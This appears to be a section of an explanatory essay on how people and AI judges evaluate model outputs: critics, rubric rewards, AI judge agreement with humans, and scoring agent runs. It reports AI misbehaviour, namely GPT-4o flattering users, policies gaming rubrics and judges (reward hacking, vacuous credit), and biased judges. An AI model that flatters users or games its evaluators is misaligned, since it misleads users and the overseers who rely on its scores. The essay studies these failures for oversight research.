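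In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who gives a thumbs-up to advice to quit their job knows that they like the response, but may not yet know whether quitting was a good idea. Training the reward model on more of these ratings would have made it better at predicting what users like, but not at judging whether the advice was good for them.

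OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The company gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. The results were good, as one would expect if the model had learned to please users. OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company has since said it will add tests for flattery and let such concerns block a release even when users' ratings are good.

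## Assisted judges, rubrics and AI judges

People who can't judge an outcome on their own can get help from a model and still give the verdict themselves. Experts can write down in advance what a good outcome must contain and have a model check each outcome against their list. Or a model can do all the judging, in which case people influence the verdicts only through the model's instructions and training data.

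### Agents that help to judge other agents

Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling* for tasks that people can't judge unaided. People first train an agent on a task they can judge. That agent then helps them judge the outcomes of a harder task, which lets them train a more capable agent, and so on.

One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. A person would have to read a whole book to give one verdict, and training needs many verdicts. So people first train AI helpers to summarise a plot, check grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people can judge the helpers' work directly, for example by comparing two summaries of the same chapter. People then compare two draft novels by reading the helpers' reports instead of the drafts, and a reward model learns from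 these verdicts in the usual way.

People use their own judgement to train the helpers and to choose between the drafts, but it makes up less of the work at each new level. The verdict also depends on what the helpers' reports cover. If no helper looks at the dialogue, training may change it in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the judging while another points out what the plan omits. They leave open whether mistakes accumulate. A helper that omits plot holes from its summaries would train the novelist to disregard them, and the novelist might later help to judge something else.

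The same idea could help people check the claim that a program has no bugs. A helper can search for an input that makes the program fail, and the person only has to check that input. If the search finds nothing, the person still has to trust that the helper searched well.

### Critics that point out flaws

Experiments have tested a single step of this scheme, in which a model criticises an answer and a person uses the criticism. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries of long passages, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. The critiques helped them find about 50% more flaws, most of them minor. People also rated the model's own summaries lower with the critiques, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without.

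Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers knew the hidden flaw. Judges found it 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted judges' criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted judges'. But assisted judges made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

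The models could also detect flaws that they didn't explain. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models detected flawed answers with how well they described the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller for larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so they knew at least one thing a good critique should mention when they ranked critiques of that code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

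CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. After people edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as before, with fewer false reports.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which probably explains part of the difference, and some may have believed false claims in the critiques.

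These experiments measured improvements in criticism but did not test whether they produce better agents. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, because testing this by training with and without critiques would have cost too much. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own, which could make training worse.

### When help makes judges worse

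*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of helping raters check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. Raters relied too much on a fact-checking model with web search when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. They did better when they saw only the search results and the evidence it had selected, but even this form of help stopped working as they gained practice.

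A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as recognising unsafe plans and deceptive answers. In one version, the model Sonnet offered three possible answers, each with a short reason. The table shows how often the majority verdict of three raters was right.

| Questions | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
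|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the raters did better on the questions that Sonnet got right but corrected far fewer of its mistakes. Correcting those mistakes is the main reason to keep a person involved. Help from Gemini, which divided questions into smaller ones, had a similar effect. The study did not separate the effect of the help from other differences between the conditions, but the drop in corrections is large. In training, a policy could learn to make the mistakes that its judges' assistant misses.

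Another way to assist judges is to show them a simulation of what an answer leads to, as in the shopping experiments. This assistance depends in the same way on the model that supplies the simulation.

### Criteria that experts write in advance

Experts can write a rubric before training starts. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote criteria for what a good answer to each conversation should include or avoid. A model then checks the answer against the criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, sent each criterion to GPT-4.1 in a separate request.

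*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models. One of its questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

Suppose answer A applies the formula and recommends the full 780, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no working. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric applied to both.

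| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the condition is severe and needs caution | 2 | Yes | No |
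| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too quickly | −1 | Yes | No |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning such verdicts into a reward:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 otherwise. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. The positive weights add up to 22, and each answer earns 9 points, so both get a reward of 0.41 and training would not favor the safe dose over the dangerous one.

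In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used different weights: 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. They gave 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall instead of subtracting points for falling into it. With these weights, answer B would win by 0.49 to 0.38. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which avoids setting weights by hand.

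The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, guided by reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. When the judge used the rubric to give each response a single overall mark, the trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than a model trained on marks given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce responses that this judge marks highly. A similar model trained on science questions improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice exam, where the score depends much less on the judge.

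A smaller experiment compared different sources for the rubric. The scores are for 1,000 HealthBench conversations that the researchers kept out of training.

| What the judge had during training | Score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote alone | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

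Models could therefore write useful criteria when they had a good answer to work from. Experts may contribute most through what they know about the question, whether they express it as criteria or as an answer.

### How a policy can exploit a rubric

A rubric always leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's medical answers before and after it was trained with a strong judge. Leading models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. According to the paper, a policy can meet more of the rubric's criteria while its answers become less precise, relevant or concise. Both sets of verdicts came from models, so they show how much a rubric can change the result, but they don't establish which answers a doctor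 would prefer.

The judge can also misapply a good criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes *vacuous credit*, in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or general safety advice even though the required content is missing. An answer that merely recommends "careful correction" might get credit for explaining the partial dose. A stronger judge can catch this error, but it can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* looks for misapplied criteria during training by grading the same responses with a stronger judge from another model family and counting the criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied.

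Answer A benefits from a different weakness. An answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

### A critic that looks for the failing criterion

A biography can contain dozens of claims, and a program may have to work on infinitely many inputs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, avoid listing all these criteria by training a critic to find one that the response fails. If a response is correct only when it meets every criterion, then

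$$\prod_{c} R(s,a,c) = \min_{c} R(s,a,c)$$

where R is 1 if response a to prompt s meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. A single failure makes both sides zero, so finding one is enough to reject the response.

For a biography, training works as follows:

1. A generator writes the biography.
2. The critic picks out a claim that it expects to be false.
3. A separate program, the validator, checks the claim against Wikipedia.
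4. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

Both models keep training, so when the generator stops making one kind of mistake, the critic has to look for another. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of its claims were correct with RLAC, compared with 86.7% with a method that checked every claim. RLAC needed 76,800 checks and the other method 438,949. The RLAC biographies contained fewer false claims on average (3.0 against 3.8), but also slightly fewer true ones (24.3 against 25.1).

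RLAC answers the objection about incomplete lists only where there is a way to check whether the critic is right. Biographies can often be checked against Wikipedia, and code can be checked by running a test. A critic of the waterfall picture could complain that a tree hides the water, but a person or another model would have to decide whether that spoils the view. Human judgement enters RLAC through the standard people choose and, for biographies, through the articles Wikipedia's editors wrote.

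### How closely AI judges agree with people

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) did this for HealthBench criteria, *SLR-Eval* (2026) for software specifications, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) for undesirable chatbot behaviour. The health figures are F1 scores, which balance performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts and equal 1 for perfect agreement.

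| Test | AI judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO* | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, 52 conversations | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| *SLR-Eval* | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |

On these tasks, the AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, or somewhat less. But the result depends on the judge and on the standard for agreement. On EUDAIMONIA, GPT-5.4 agreed with people only 81.1% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 66% to 96% agreement with experts across 13 studies. In one of these, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

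High average agreement between AI judges and humans can also hide poor agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) measured this agreement on replies to users with signs of psychosis, using a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A panel of three models scored 0.74 overall, but between 0.34 and 0.97 on individual criteria. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found close agreement on whether a response refused a request, but less on whether it had a sound basis in psychology. The AI judge's marks for the latter were on average 0.56 and 0.94 points higher than those of the two human raters. *TASTE* found that even the best model agreed with experts about proposals for AI safety research barely more often than chance.

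*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases in AI judges towards long answers, flattery and answers that include claims of their own quality. AI judges may also favour their own outputs or those of related models. As a precaution, JHealthBench-L reports a model's rank under a second judge whenever the main judge comes from the model's developer.

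Some biases matter less in training than in ranking models. If the judge adds the same bonus to every response's score, this does no harm in training, even if the judge is a copy of the policy, as in the story experiments by Motwani and colleagues. But if the judge gives higher scores to responses that sound more like its own writing, training will push the policy towards that style.

A judge's leniency can also vary between criteria. In MeditronFO, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation, and stricter on general ones. Training a policy with Gemma instead of GPT-4.1 would therefore shift reward towards the conversation-specific criteria.

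Tests of agreement also use existing responses, which may be easier to judge than those that a policy finds by searching for high scores.

### Scoring a whole agent run

Tests can show whether a coding agent has fixed a bug, but they give the same reward to a direct repair and to one that followed dozens of pointless commands. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a rubric score for the whole run. For each bug, a model writes criteria about which files the agent should change, what kind of edit it should make, whether it avoids useless repetition, and how many steps it should need. A reward model then gives the run a score between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues call this a process reward model, but it gives only one score per run, so it is outcome supervision by a judge that sees the agent's steps.

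The reward combines this score with the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \end{cases}$$

γ lies between one half and 1. If it is 0.8, a failed run with an excellent rubric score of 0.9 earns 0.18, while a successful run with a poor score of 0.1 earns 0.82. However well the agent games the rubric, a failed run can't beat a successful one. When every run fails, the rubric score still gives the agent something to learn from, but it may then learn to look orderly without getting closer to a fix.

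On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, adding the rubric score raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter model from 61.1% to 63.5%. This gain of 12 problems could be partly luck, although a smaller model improved by a similar amount. Both models also used about 10% less text per problem.

### When nobody looks at the outcomes

SWE-TRACE uses most of the same methods as the experiments with robots and Atari games, including a reward model that learns from comparisons of attempts. But the comparisons come from tests and from a model that judges by the rubric, so no person has to watch the attempts.

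Human judgement still enters through the tests, the instructions for writing rubrics, and the data that trained the judging model, all of which predate the behaviour they help to judge. People probably wouldn't have written a criterion against the robot hand's fake grasp before seeing it.

The argument for the method also changes, because it assumed that a person would evaluate the outcomes. If a model evaluates them instead, the argument depends on how well that model judges, which people can find out only by checking some of its judgements.

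Human judges could concentrate on the cases where the model is unsure. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checking model correctly classified 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of the 280 on which it was least confident. People correctly classified 71.3% of those 280, and using their verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also had evidence from the model, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

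Shi and colleagues had less success on their wider range of tasks. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and the unassisted raters' answer would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best rule for choosing did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. A model may also be confidently wrong about outputs that exploit its blind spots, so people still need to check the outputs it scores highest.
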